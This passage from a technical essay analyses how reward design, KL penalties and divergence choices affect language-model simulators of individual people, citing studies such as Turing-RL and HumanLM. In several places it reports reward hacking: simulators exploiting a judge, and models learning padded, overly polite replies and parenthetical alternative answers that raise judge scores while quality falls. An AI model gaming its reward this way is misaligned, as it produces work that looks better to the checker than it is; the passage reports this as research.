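The reinforcement learning part alone would remove the reasoning that leads to rejections, for the same reason that a similarity reward removes the rejections themselves. The SFT part can correct this by making rejections more likely after reasoning that favors approval, until their overall probability is right again. Keeping both parts is therefore important for rare responses such as rejections.

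### Turing-RL: rewarding replies that pass as the person's

Turing-RL, published by Wang and colleagues in June 2026, is the best-developed judge-based method for simulating individuals. It rewards replies that could pass for the person's, while similarity and log-probability rewards favor matching the single recorded reply.

A language-model judge, Qwen3.5-397B, reads samples of the person's earlier writing, the current context, and two replies in random order, one real and one simulated. It gives a score s from 1 (the real reply is definitely the human one) to 7 (the simulated reply is). A score of 4 means that it can't tell. The reward is

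r = ( min(s, 5) − 1 ) / 6

so an undecided judge gives 0.5, and the most that any reply can earn is 0.67.

The simulator is Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Training begins with SFT on real replies, each paired with reasoning that another copy of the model wrote after seeing the reply. GRPO then compares four simulated replies to each context. Replies that are much longer or shorter than the real one lose some reward. The data come from PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and AI assistants, and from Reddit discussions, with about 1,300 users in each. The test users do not appear in the training data, so a single model must learn to imitate new people from samples of their writing in the prompt.

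The judge scores a reply on what it responds to, what the writer was trying to do, and style, and deducts points for faults such as sounding like an assistant. In one example from training, a user who wrote short, lowercase messages asked where rain comes from, and then whether it was safe to drink. In place of the second question, the simulator asked what the water cycle was. The judge gave the simulated question a 3, mainly because it had a capital letter and a question mark. It scored slightly higher than the real question for relevance, so the comparison came down to style.

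Wang and colleagues then asked 360 people to pick the real reply out of pairs. For each method and dataset, they collected 600 judgments covering 100 users. The table gives the share of judgments in which people took the simulated reply for the real one, with 95% intervals:

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.49 ± 0.061 | 0.41 ± 0.045 |
| Similarity reward | 0.50 ± 0.055 | 0.52 ± 0.049 |
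| Turing reward | 0.57 ± 0.050 | 0.50 ± 0.051 |

On chat, the Turing reward beat both SFT (p = 0.044) and the similarity reward (p = 0.022). On Reddit, it beat SFT (p = 0.0095) but not the similarity reward (p = 0.61).

A perfect simulator would score 0.5 in the long run, because its replies would come from the person's own distribution and no judge could do better than guess. A higher score therefore isn't always better. At 0.57, people could tell the replies apart to some extent but tended to mistake the simulator's reply for the person's, so a judge who always chose the reply that looked less human would have been right 57% of the time. The SFT and similarity models scored closer to 0.5 on chat, which made them harder to distinguish from the person.

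The cap is meant to limit this effect. A score of 6 or 7 means the judge confidently labels the human reply as machine-written, and Wang and colleagues saw simulators exploit the judge in this way in early experiments. With the cap, scores above 5 earn no extra reward. But a 5 still earns more than a 4, so training still rewards replies that look slightly more like the person than her real ones do.

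### What human-likeness rewards do to rare responses

People sometimes reply in ways that are untypical of them, and this gives a narrow simulator an advantage. A judge who knows the habits of the person in the worked example might assume that the more typical of two replies is the real one. This judge would give a score of 4 if both replies were of the same kind, 7 if the simulated reply were more typical, and 1 if it were less typical. A simulator that always approves would then tie when she approved and win when she did anything else, for a win rate of 0.65 and an average reward of 0.55 with the cap. A perfect simulator would have a win rate of 0.5 and an average reward of 0.43. The cap lowers the reward for always approving, but that is still the best strategy available.

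A different judge might give higher scores to replies that a machine would be unlikely to write. It would favor rejections, which are 50 times as common in the person's replies as in the pretrained model's, so the simulator would maximize its reward by rejecting every plan. With either fixed judge, some reply scores highest, and the average reward is highest when the simulator always gives that reply. The actual judge's instructions are to treat the history as evidence and to accept a plausible change of topic, which weakens the first tendency. They can't remove the problem, because the judge scores one reply at a time without information about how often the simulator gives it.

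A pairwise test can also miss the damage. With the judge who prefers typical replies, the narrow simulator wins 52.6% of comparisons, which is within the margin of error of the human study. The broad simulator wins only 44.5%, because the judge can spot its bland praise. If people judge roughly this way, a test of single pairs is much better at detecting what a simulator invents than what it omits.

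Wang and colleagues' automatic measures cover human-likeness, similarity to the recorded reply, and how specific a reply is to the context and the user. None measures how much replies to the same context vary, and the test outputs can't be used to measure this either, because each of their own models generated only one reply per test case. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.6 on chat and 0.4 on Reddit. Even a simulator that had learned the person's probabilities perfectly would reject only one plan in 97 at 0.6 and one in 790 at 0.4, while she rejects one in 20.

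The results support a more limited claim, that the Turing reward makes individual replies more convincing. It did not reduce their similarity to the recorded replies. The gain also held on dialogues about tasks such as booking a ride, which the chat models had not trained on. Another judge rated the Turing-trained model's replies in these dialogues at 3.86 on the seven-point scale, compared with 3.65 for the similarity reward and 3.27 for SFT.

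### Why Gandhi and colleagues found that judges made things worse

Experiments by Gandhi and colleagues seem to contradict these results. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to write the next turn in conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 short everyday dialogues. One group of models received rewards from a judge that scored how similar a reply was to the real one and how much of the real reply's information it included. The other group learned from the log-probability of the real reply. Two annotators compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones and could declare a tie.

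| Training | Average log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| SFT | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge, without reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training while the replies got worse. The models learned to write long, overly polite replies full of repeated affirmations, to copy earlier turns, and to put several alternative replies in parentheses. Listing alternatives can raise the similarity score when the model can't predict the real reply. Filtering out some of these habits and rewarding suitable length only led to new ones.

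With so few annotations, the difference between SFT and log-probability training with reasoning could easily be due to chance, but the judge-trained models clearly failed. The −10.2 figure may be so extreme partly because the reasoning commits the model to one reply and leaves almost no probability for the reply the person gave.

Differences in setup can explain the conflict with Turing-RL. Gandhi and colleagues used the same three-billion-parameter model as both the judge and the model being trained. They found that the judge's weaknesses were much harder to exploit in Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge that was too expensive to train with. Wang and colleagues used a judge with about 50 times as many parameters as the simulator. They also started from a model that had already learned from real replies, while the judge-trained models on DailyDialog started from an assistant. Wang and colleagues'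 similarity reward also worked well under these conditions, which suggests that the judge's strength and the starting model matter more than whether the score measures similarity or human-likeness.

The log-probability methods also differed, so Wang and colleagues' baseline is a weak test of the method that won on DailyDialog. It did worse than both judge rewards in their automatic evaluation, so they left it out of the human study. But they had dropped the SFT part of the gradient, the part that can restore a rare reply after the reasoning has settled on a common one, because training was more stable without it. They also divided the log-probability by the length of the reply. This shifts the optimum from the person's reply frequencies to frequencies proportional to those divided by reply length. If her rejections were four times as long as her other replies, the optimal rejection rate under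 this reward would be 1.3% instead of 5%.

The two studies also measured success differently. Gandhi and colleagues' annotators chose the more natural and appropriate reply from unnamed speakers, while Wang and colleagues' participants read a particular user's messages and then chose the reply that user had written. Only Gandhi and colleagues report the log-probability of held-out real replies, which falls sharply when a model gives almost no probability to things people do say. This measure is barely affected by what kind of reply a model invents, but applying it to the Turing-trained simulators would show whether rare replies became less likely as the simulators became more convincing.

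The two studies show that a judge's reward can improve or ruin individual replies, depending on how strong the judge is. Neither shows that the reward preserves how often a person says different things, and the algebra suggests that it won't.

### HumanLM: rewarding the state behind a response

*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tries to make similarity a better reward by comparing the state of mind behind the user's words. A user may express the same disagreement through sarcasm or blunt criticism, and a model that imitates the text may learn the emojis but miss the disagreement. The method trains the simulator to describe six aspects of the user's state: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and manner of communicating. A judge scores how well each description fits the recorded reply. The simulator also reasons about these states and then writes a full reply, and the judge scores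 how many of the recorded reply's key points it captures.

The tests cover six datasets, including news comments, book reviews and work emails, with 216,000 responses from 26,000 users. On a scale from 0 to 100, HumanLM's replies scored 13.2 on average. A model trained with the same kind of judge on replies alone scored 10.4, the original eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 9.5, and the SFT model scored 6.5. Wu and colleagues report that the SFT replies matched users' tone well but were too long and often took the opposite side from the user.

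Some of SFT's low score may come from the metric. Measuring similarity to a single recorded reply penalizes a simulator for varying its replies as the person does, which is why the perfect copy in the worked example scored below constant approval. When a model takes a user's less common position, it will usually disagree with the record, even if it takes that position exactly as often as the user does. The metric probably isn't the whole explanation, because SFT also scored below the model it started from.

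HumanLM's stated objective also favors typical replies. It treats a reply as a set of states and minimizes mismatches with the recorded reply, counting both missing states and states that shouldn't be there. If the recorded reply contains a state with probability P, leaving that state out adds P mismatches on average, and including it adds 1 − P. The best reply therefore includes a state only if it is more likely than not, which excludes a firm objection that appears in 5% of the person's replies.

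The approach could still help with rare responses that have a detectable cause. By reasoning about the person's goals and values, the simulator may notice that she would object to a particular plan, which would raise the probability of an objection to that plan above one half. The gains on unseen posts suggest that the simulator picks up more of what users care about, but it is unclear from the averages whether this extends to their rarer positions.

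In a live test, 111 people replied to a Reddit post and then rated three simulated replies for similarity to their own. HumanLM's reply was rated highest in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% for the original model with reasoning and 27.9% for the model trained on replies alone. The test didn't include the SFT model, so it doesn't show whether people would also rate that model poorly, as the judge did. Each person wrote only one reply, and Wu and colleagues leave diversity to future work, though they note that a user might not write the same reply twice.

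### Consistency rewards and real inconsistency

A simulator can also drift out of character. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, describe simulated patients with depression who become cheerful after a turn or two of counseling. This is a form of invention, and it makes the simulator useless for testing a therapy chatbot. They propose three measures, each scored by a language-model judge:

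- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of a speaker's lines that agree with the written profile.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines that agree with every earlier line.
- Question-and-answer consistency checks whether questions about the person have the same answers in the conversation as in the profile.

Training used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. It raised that measure over the original eight-billion-parameter Llama model by 58.5% in open conversation, 20.6% for simulated students and 37.6% for simulated patients, and outperformed SFT on all three. The profiles were synthetic, so the comparison included no real person's replies. The experiment shows that the simulators stuck to their descriptions, but not that following a description makes a simulator behave like an actual person.

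With a real person, the result depends on what the profile leaves out. If it says she supports colleagues' plans and adds a caveat, the judge will probably mark her rare rejections as inconsistent, and training will remove them. Bland praise, which she doesn't give, may well pass as supportive and survive training. A more careful profile might mention that she occasionally rejects a plan, but a judge that scores one line at a time can't detect whether the simulator does so 5% or 50% of the time.

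Line-to-line consistency would penalise a change of mind even more. Each line must agree with every earlier line, so someone who drops an objection halfway through a conversation would be penalised then and again each time she repeats her new view. A simulator that maximised this measure would never change its answers, although real people do, as the gambling experiments showed. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats identity as static and may penalise justified shifts in tone or perspective.

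Rewards for resisting manipulation have a similar effect. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards the simulated customer for staying consistent with its profile and for spotting manipulation and arguing back. This corrects the tendency of simulated customers to give in too easily. But many real customers sometimes fall for a false deadline, and a simulator of one of them should fall for it about as often as that customer does.

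A builder can avoid these problems by measuring how consistent the person is and training toward that level. If she contradicts herself in one long conversation out of ten, the simulator should too. This target is a rate across a set of conversations, so the builder can't express it as a score for each line. The builder also needs enough of her conversations to estimate the rate, and a judge that can distinguish her changes of mind from the simulator's lapses.

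## A KL penalty toward a pretrained model

A fixed score pushes a simulator toward a single reply, so developers who train with one usually add a term to the objective that penalizes the simulator for departing from a reference model. The reference is either the pretrained model or a version of it they have already tuned. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) used an early form of this penalty in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained one network on data by maximum likelihood, then trained another by reinforcement learning with the first network's next-token probabilities as a prior. They wanted to preserve what the first network had learned and the variety of its samples.

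The penalty helps keep the text fluent, because the pretrained reference model rarely writes nonsense. But it also pulls the simulator toward that model's reply frequencies, which reflect how a great many other people reply.

### The best simulator under a penalised reward

With R(y) as the score of reply y and β as the strength of the penalty, training usually maximises

J(q) = Σ_y q(y|x) · R(y) − β · KL(q‖ref)

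Writing out the KL divergence and collecting everything under one sum gives

J(q) = −β · Σ_y q(y|x) · log [ q(y|x) / ( ref(y|x) · exp(R(y)/β) ) ]

The product ref · exp(R/β) doesn't sum to 1 over all replies, but dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into a distribution:

g(y|x) = ref(y|x) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective is then −β · KL(q‖g) + β · log Z. Since Z doesn't depend on the simulator, the objective is highest when q equals g. Training on a penalised reward is therefore reverse-KL training toward the target g.

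The table shows this target for two scoring functions in the worked example, with β = 0.1 and the pretrained model as the reference. One is the earlier similarity score. The other is a judge that gives 1 to approvals, requests for data and rejections, and 0 to bland praise.

| Reply | Person | Pretrained model | Target with similarity score | Target with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: approves with the usual caveat | 70% | 40% | 95.0% | 66.6% |
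| B: asks for more data | 24.9% | 20% | 5.0% | 33.3% |
| C: rejects over a hidden flaw | 5% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.17% |
| D: bland praise | 0.1% | 39.9% | 0.03% | 0.003% |

Without a penalty, the simulator trained on the similarity score always approved. With the penalty, it still approves 95% of the time and rejects about one plan in a million, compared with one in a thousand for the pretrained model. No choice of β fixes this, because a very large β only brings the simulator back to the pretrained model's rejection rate, and any smaller β gives fewer rejections.

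*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, the penalised optimum does too, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof applies to this example, since one in a million is more than zero, but a simulator that objects so rarely is in practice no different from one that never objects.

The judge causes a different problem. It removes the bland praise, but the simulator still rejects only 0.17% of plans. Because the judge scores rejections as highly as approvals, their relative frequency comes from the reference model, which approves 400 plans for each one it rejects.

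Setting g equal to p and solving for R shows which score would recover the person:

R(y) = β · log [ p(y|x) / ref(y|x) ]

plus any constant. At β = 0.1, this is 0.056 for approval, 0.022 for a request for data, 0.391 for a rejection and −0.599 for praise. Rejections need the highest score because they are the replies that the pretrained model most underestimates.

A discriminator can estimate the ratio p/ref from the person's records. The developer would train it once, on equal numbers of her replies and the reference model's, and use β times its log-odds as the reward. In adversarial imitation, a discriminator that stopped learning would lead the simulator to reject every plan. Here the KL penalty prevents this, and the optimal rejection rate is exactly the person's.

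This works only if the scale of the reward matches β. If the developer halved β without changing the reward, the target would be p²/ref, rescaled to sum to 1, and the simulator would reject 62% of plans. Doubling β instead would reduce the rejection rate to 0.9%. A mailbox without rejections would also make this discriminator inaccurate, as it would any other.

### The Bayesian reading

The formula for g has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference model as the prior, exp(R/β) as the evidence and g as the posterior. For a simulator, the prior describes how people in general reply, and the evidence should describe how this person differs from them.

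For g to be the person's distribution, exp(R/β) has to equal the ratio of her probability of giving each reply to the reference model's, which is a demanding condition on the reward. A similarity score does not measure this ratio. It is high for approvals because they resemble her typical reply, even though the pretrained model's approval rate needs to rise by a factor of only 1.75.

Korbak and colleagues also separate choosing a target from approximating it, so a developer can tell which one went wrong. The judge's 0.17% rejection rate is a fault in the target, because a simulator that rejected 0.17% of plans would have solved its training problem perfectly. More computing power or a better optimiser would only bring the simulator closer to that incorrect rate.

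They also argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for tuning language models. Maximising reward without the penalty degrades the model, while methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well, so they attribute the success to the divergence. They concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing β. It also doesn't explain why the average reward in one set of experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

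### What β can and cannot change

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analyse the target by comparing two replies at a time, which makes Z cancel:

log [ g(y₁) / g(y₂) ] = log [ ref(y₁) / ref(y₂) ] + ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) ) / β

If two replies have the same score, the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model, for any β. Lowering β to give the judge more influence would remove a little more praise, but the simulator would still produce 400 approvals per rejection.

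If the scores differ, the difference is divided by β and then exponentiated. Developers often use a β of about 0.001. At that setting, if two replies are equally common in the reference model, a score difference of 0.1 makes the better-scoring one more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. If the better-scoring reply is rarer in the reference model, β determines which reply is more probable under the simulator. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, with scores of 0.75 and 1, the better-scoring reply becomes more probable when β falls below about 0.13.

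A small β also requires a more accurate reward than any language-model judge is likely to provide. At β = 0.1, matching the person's ratio of rejections to approvals requires rejections to score 0.335 more than approvals. If a judge overrates rejections by 0.1, the simulator's ratio is 2.7 times too high. At β = 0.01, the same error makes it about 22,000 times too high.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a related result for models learning to solve problems with checkable answers. Under a fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy once that strategy's reward exceeds the others' by enough relative to β. In their experiments, accuracy eventually collapsed under several common training methods, including versions with each penalty.

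GX-Chen and colleagues tested the case of equal scores by asking a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted. Across a range of β values and random seeds, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers in all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty. In most runs that answer was 1, which the original model already favored.

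The formula for the target explains why training didn't correct that preference, but it doesn't fully explain the collapse. At the optimum, the two answers would keep their original proportions, so a run that settled on 2 must have moved away from them, probably through the drift among equally good answers that Sinha and colleagues described. The penalty opposes this drift, but its reverse-KL gradient is very weak for rare answers.

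### A penalty in the forward direction

Since reverse KL tends to drop rare responses, a developer might try penalising KL(ref‖q) instead. The part of this objective that depends on the simulator is

Σ_y q(y|x) · R(y) + β · Σ_y ref(y|x) · log q(y|x)

At the best q, moving a little probability from one reply to another must not change the total. The derivative R + β · ref/q therefore has the same value, Λ, for every reply, which gives

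q(y|x) = β · ref(y|x) / ( Λ − R(y) )

Λ has to be larger than the highest score, and only one such value makes the probabilities sum to 1. (The formula assumes that the reference model gives some probability to the best-scoring reply.)

A difference in scores now affects the probabilities through a division instead of an exponential, so it is much less destructive. With the similarity score and β = 0.1, the simulator rejects about one plan in 8,200 instead of one in a million, but it also returns bland praise 4.6% of the time instead of 0.03%. With the judge, rejections stay at about the same rate, 0.16%, while praise rises from 0.003% to 3.8%. Replies with equal scores keep the reference model's ratios under this penalty too.

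A forward KL penalty also doesn't turn the training into forward-KL training. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, the gradient of the penalized objective is not the gradient of a forward KL divergence toward any fixed target. Solving for such a target gives an expression that contains the simulator's own probabilities, so the target isn't fixed. Using a forward KL penalty is therefore not enough reason to expect mass-covering behavior.

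The penalty in the code may also differ from the one in the paper. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that GRPO, designed with a reverse penalty, may in effect have estimated a forward one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, note that the direction of the KL and the formula for estimating it vary across the literature. A builder who cares about rare responses has reason to check which penalty the software computes.

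### Correcting the reward for the reference model

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the scores so that all good replies become equally probable. It picks an anchor z, the good reply that the reference model gives most often, and replaces the score of every reply above a quality threshold with

R(z) + β · ( log ref(z|x) − log ref(y|x) )

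The rarer a good reply is in the reference model, the larger its bonus. Putting the new score into the formula for g cancels ref(y|x), so every good reply has the same probability as the anchor. Replies below the threshold keep their original scores. In practice, the anchor comes from the current batch of samples, and the change takes two lines of code.

On the task with 1 and 2, many runs with MARA gave the two answers about equally often and still learned the format. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on open-ended requests and scored it with a reward model that training had not used:

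| Training | Score from the unused reward model | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO, another reinforcement learning method | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the scores and 0.25 for the number of distinct kinds, so the evidence for greater variety is suggestive at best. A measure of variety in meaning did not improve. In a third test, designing drug molecules, MARA found a somewhat larger number of distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard method within the same budget (6,834 against 6,569 on one task), but their broader structural variety was about the same.

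These tasks reward a model for finding many good answers. A simulator needs to match the person's frequencies, but MARA replaces the reference model's frequencies with equal ones. In the worked example, with the judge that accepts A, B and C, the simulator would reject a third of all plans, while she rejects 5%. If the outputs were full texts, every acceptable wording would be equally probable, so the rate of each kind of reply would depend on how many ways there are to phrase it.

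The mechanism is still useful. Subtracting β · log ref(y|x) from a reward removes the reference model's influence on the frequencies, and adding β times an estimate of log p(y|x) would replace it with the person's. The resulting reward is the one that recovered her distribution earlier.

### Adding the penalty to direct imitation

A builder can also add a pull toward the reference model to training that imitates the person directly. The result depends on the direction of both divergences. If both are forward, the training minimises

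KL(p‖q) + β · KL(ref‖q)

The terms that involve the simulator are −Σ_y ( p + β · ref ) · log q. This is 1+β times the cross-entropy for a single distribution, the weighted average of the person and the reference model, so the optimum is that average:

q(y|x) = ( p(y|x) + β · ref(y|x) ) / ( 1 + β )

In practice, this means fine-tuning on her recorded replies mixed with the reference model's replies to the same emails, with β generated replies for each recorded one.

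If both are reverse, the two divergences combine into

(1+β) · Σ_y q(y|x) · log [ q(y|x) / ( p(y|x)^(1/(1+β)) · ref(y|x)^(β/(1+β)) ) ]

and the optimum is the weighted geometric mean of the two distributions, rescaled to sum to 1. At β = 1, each probability is proportional to the square root of p · ref. This version needs the person's probabilities, or a substitute for them, like any other training with reverse KL.

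The remaining combination is maximum likelihood on her replies with the usual reverse penalty. Setting the derivative to the same value, κ, for every reply gives

p(y|x) / q(y|x) − β · log [ q(y|x) / ref(y|x) ] = κ

This has no simple solution for q, but a short numerical search finds the κ for which the probabilities sum to 1. It is 0.855 at β = 1 and 0.941 at β = 0.1.

| Objective | β | A | B | C | D |
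|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL to both | 1 | 55.0% | 22.5% | 2.6% | 20.0% |
| Reverse KL to both | 1 | 67.9% | 28.6% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| Likelihood with reverse penalty | 1 | 57.5% | 24.0% | 1.4% | 17.1% |
| Forward KL to both | 0.1 | 67.3% | 24.5% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| Reverse KL to both | 0.1 | 70.3% | 25.8% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Likelihood with reverse penalty | 0.1 | 70.2% | 25.8% | 3.8% | 0.2% |

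With a strong penalty, the average keeps half of each distribution, including half of her rejections and half of the pretrained model's praise. The geometric mean is low wherever either distribution is low, so it removes most of the praise, which she hardly ever gives, and most of the rejections, which the pretrained model hardly ever gives.

At β = 1, the geometric mean is closer to the person than the average is, even by forward KL (0.069 nats against 0.223). So the objective that loses more of the rejections can still have the lower forward KL, and the divergence alone wouldn't show that they were lost.

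As β falls, likelihood training with the usual reverse penalty suppresses replies the person never gives much more strongly. Such a reply has p = 0, so in the equation above its probability is exp(−κ/β) times the reference model's. This factor is 43% at β = 1 but less than one in ten thousand at β = 0.1. With the average, the corresponding factor is β/(1+β), which falls only from a half to one eleventh. A builder who has only the person's replies can use either method. When β is small, the average preserves slightly more of her rejections, while the reverse penalty removes nearly all of the invented praise.

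### Choosing the reference model

All of these results depend on which model is the reference. The raw pretrained model, the broadest choice, gives at least some probability to most things a particular person might say, but it also reflects everyone else's habits.

An assistant-tuned model writes more cleanly than a pretrained one, but Kang and colleagues found that such models predict human text less well than they predict their own. They may also be too agreeable to serve as a prior for someone who sometimes objects. Suppose an assistant rejected one plan in 100,000 and gave replies of kind A or B 40% of the time. After training with the generous judge, the simulator would still reject only about one plan in 40,000.

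In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reference is usually the model that SFT has just produced, which for a simulator is already tuned on the person's replies. If the broad simulator is the reference and the generous judge supplies the reward at β = 0.1, the target is 68.9% approvals, 25.6% requests for data, 5.6% rejections and practically no praise, which is very close to the person. Maximum likelihood recovered the rare rejections, the judge's reward removed the invented praise, and the penalty kept the other frequencies in place.

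The recipe fails if either part is wrong. With the narrow simulator as the reference, rejections stay at 0.1%, because the judge's scores don't favor them. With the broad simulator and the similarity score, rejections fall to one in 30,000. The reward should therefore only remove things the person wouldn't say, and score everything she would say equally.

An SFT model can also be overconfident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studies reference models fitted to an expert's demonstrations. In one experiment, the reference's average action always achieved 60% of the best possible performance, and only the spread of its actions varied. As the spread shrank toward zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and training became unstable or made little progress. An SFT model that has memorised single replies is similarly too narrow, so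 the KL term would heavily penalise the simulator for anything else the person might have said. Measuring the loss on held-out replies is a useful check before using the model as a reference.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the reference model passes on its bias even when the reward represents people's preferences perfectly, and that replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence doesn't remove it. In their experiments with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the reference model usually gave one of two random responses to the same prompt almost all of their combined probability, perhaps because longer texts have much lower probabilities. The 400 to 1 ratio in the worked example is therefore small compared with the ratios between individual texts.

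Xiao and colleagues tried dropping the reference model and rewarding entropy instead, which makes the target proportional to exp(R). With a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, the text became incoherent. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty. With the larger Llama model, the increase was much smaller, from 5.48 to 7.15. They suspect the cause is the enormous number of meaningless token sequences, which a reward model scores unreliably.

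Their working version applies the entropy term to responses whose probability under the reference model is above a threshold, and the KL penalty to the rest. It reduced the divergence from the reward model's preferences from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama. The threshold is the weak point for a simulator, because an unusual reply may fall below it and end up with the reference model's frequency instead of the person's.

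### When the pull helps

So far the examples have assumed that the simulator can learn the person's frequencies from her records. With few records it can't, and a pull toward a reasonable reference can help. Suppose she has answered n similar requests and the builder averages the observed frequencies with the reference model's. With m = βn, the result is

q = ( n · observed + m · ref ) / ( n + m )

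so the penalty works like m extra replies written by the reference model. (Statisticians would recognise this as a Bayesian estimate with a Dirichlet prior.) The same m corresponds to a smaller β as the number of records grows.

More extra replies reduce the random error in the observed frequencies but increase the bias toward the reference model. Judged by expected squared error, the best number is

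m = ( 1 − Σ_y p(y|x)² ) / Σ_y ( p(y|x) − ref(y|x) )²

For the pretrained model in the worked example, this is 0.445/0.253, or about 1.8. The pretrained model is worth fewer than two of her own replies, no matter how many the builder has. With 20 records, the best β would be about 0.09.

A closer reference helps much more. Suppose a model tuned on her colleagues' replies gave the four kinds 60%, 30%, 3% and 7% of the time, which would make the best m 25. If her 20 recorded replies contained no rejection, this reference would restore a rejection rate of 1.7%, but it would also make 3.9% of replies bland praise. The pretrained model, with its own best m, would restore only one rejection in about 12,000 replies.

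These calculations treat the four kinds of reply in isolation, but a language model also learns from other contexts, so the numbers wouldn't carry over directly to a real simulator. The penalty's effect should still depend on the reference model. The penalty can fill a gap in the records only with responses that the reference model gives about as often as the person would, and it also pulls the simulator toward the reference model's other habits.

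### Training toward an explicit target

A penalised reward defines its target indirectly. A developer can instead specify the target distribution explicitly and choose which divergence from it to minimise. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) introduced f-DPG, a method that does this for any f-divergence. The model generates a sample, and training computes g/q, the sample's probability under the target divided by its probability under the current model. Apart from constants, the reward is g/q for forward KL, log(g/q) for reverse KL and log(1 + g/q) for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For total variation, it is a fixed bonus when the model's probability for the sample is below the target's and a fixed penalty when it is above. Adversarial imitation uses similar rewards but has to estimate the ratio with a discriminator.

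Go and colleagues tested these divergences mainly on a small GPT-2 model. In one experiment, the target was the optimal distribution for a sentiment reward with a KL penalty at β = 0.1. Training with reverse KL produced the most positive text, but the text had low variety. It reached the lowest reverse KL but did not reduce the other three divergences, while each of the other methods reduced all four. The differences persisted in larger models, up to 1.5 billion parameters. When the model was flexible enough to match the target exactly, variety under reverse KL fell at first and then recovered.

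Another experiment's target required a particular word in every text. Some of these words were as rare as "Wikileaks", which appeared in about eight of every million texts from the original model. Training on forward KL did worse than every alternative it could be compared with, even when measured by forward KL. Go and colleagues suspect that the reward's high variance is the cause. When the person is the target, a rejection by the narrow simulator has a g/q of 50 but appears only once in a thousand replies. SFT avoids this problem because its samples come from the person. The advantage of forward KL for rare responses therefore depends partly on having real replies to train on, and it weakens when the simulator has to find those responses itself. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gave the most consistent balance between meeting the target and keeping variety.

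Researchers disagree about how much the choice of divergence matters. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame the loss of variety in reinforcement learning on reverse KL. Their method, DMPO, samples a group of answers and gives each a target share proportional to exp(R/α), where R is the reward and α is a temperature. It then trains the model's relative probabilities toward those shares, approximating forward KL with a squared error for stability. On hard optimisation problems, its solutions scored 43.9% on a measure of quality, against 40.1% for GRPO. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, also argue that researchers have neglected alternatives to the reverse-KL penalty.

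GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of rare responses to the target. A flexible model that fully minimises either divergence will reach the same target, so if the target leaves out rare responses, the simulator will too. The later version of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), adds that changing the penalty changes both the target and the divergence that training minimises. DMPO also changes both, because its shares within a group ignore how common each answer is in the reference model. Its results therefore can't show which change helped. For a simulator, the target matters more when the scores are equal, since every penalty discussed here then preserves the reference model's ratios. The divergence matters more when a rare response scores lower or the model can't fit the target.

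Explicit targets can also express something that a score for single replies cannot, which is how often a kind of reply should occur. Go and colleagues use targets of the form

g(y|x) ∝ ref(y|x) · exp( Σ_i λ_i · φ_i(y) )

where each φ_i measures a feature of the text and the training sets each λ_i so that the feature has a chosen average. They used this to ask for equal numbers of biographies with mostly female and mostly male pronouns. In a related test, they tried to make text about Muslims as respectful as text about Christians. A classifier's rating of the former rose from 68% to 80% of its rating of the latter, so training moved the model toward the requested level without reaching it.

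A builder could apply the same method to a person's rejection rate. The feature would be 1 for a rejection and 0 otherwise, with its average set to 5%. With the narrow simulator as the reference, this constraint alone gives 70.4% approvals, 24.6% requests for data, 5% rejections and 0.05% praise, which is almost exactly the person's distribution. The builder would need enough of her replies to estimate the rate, but not her probability for any particular text. If the same λ applies to all plans, it multiplies the odds of rejection by the same factor for each, so the extra rejections will fall on the right plans only if the simulator has some ability to recognise flawed ones.

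## Experiments on simulated individuals and how to measure lost and invented responses

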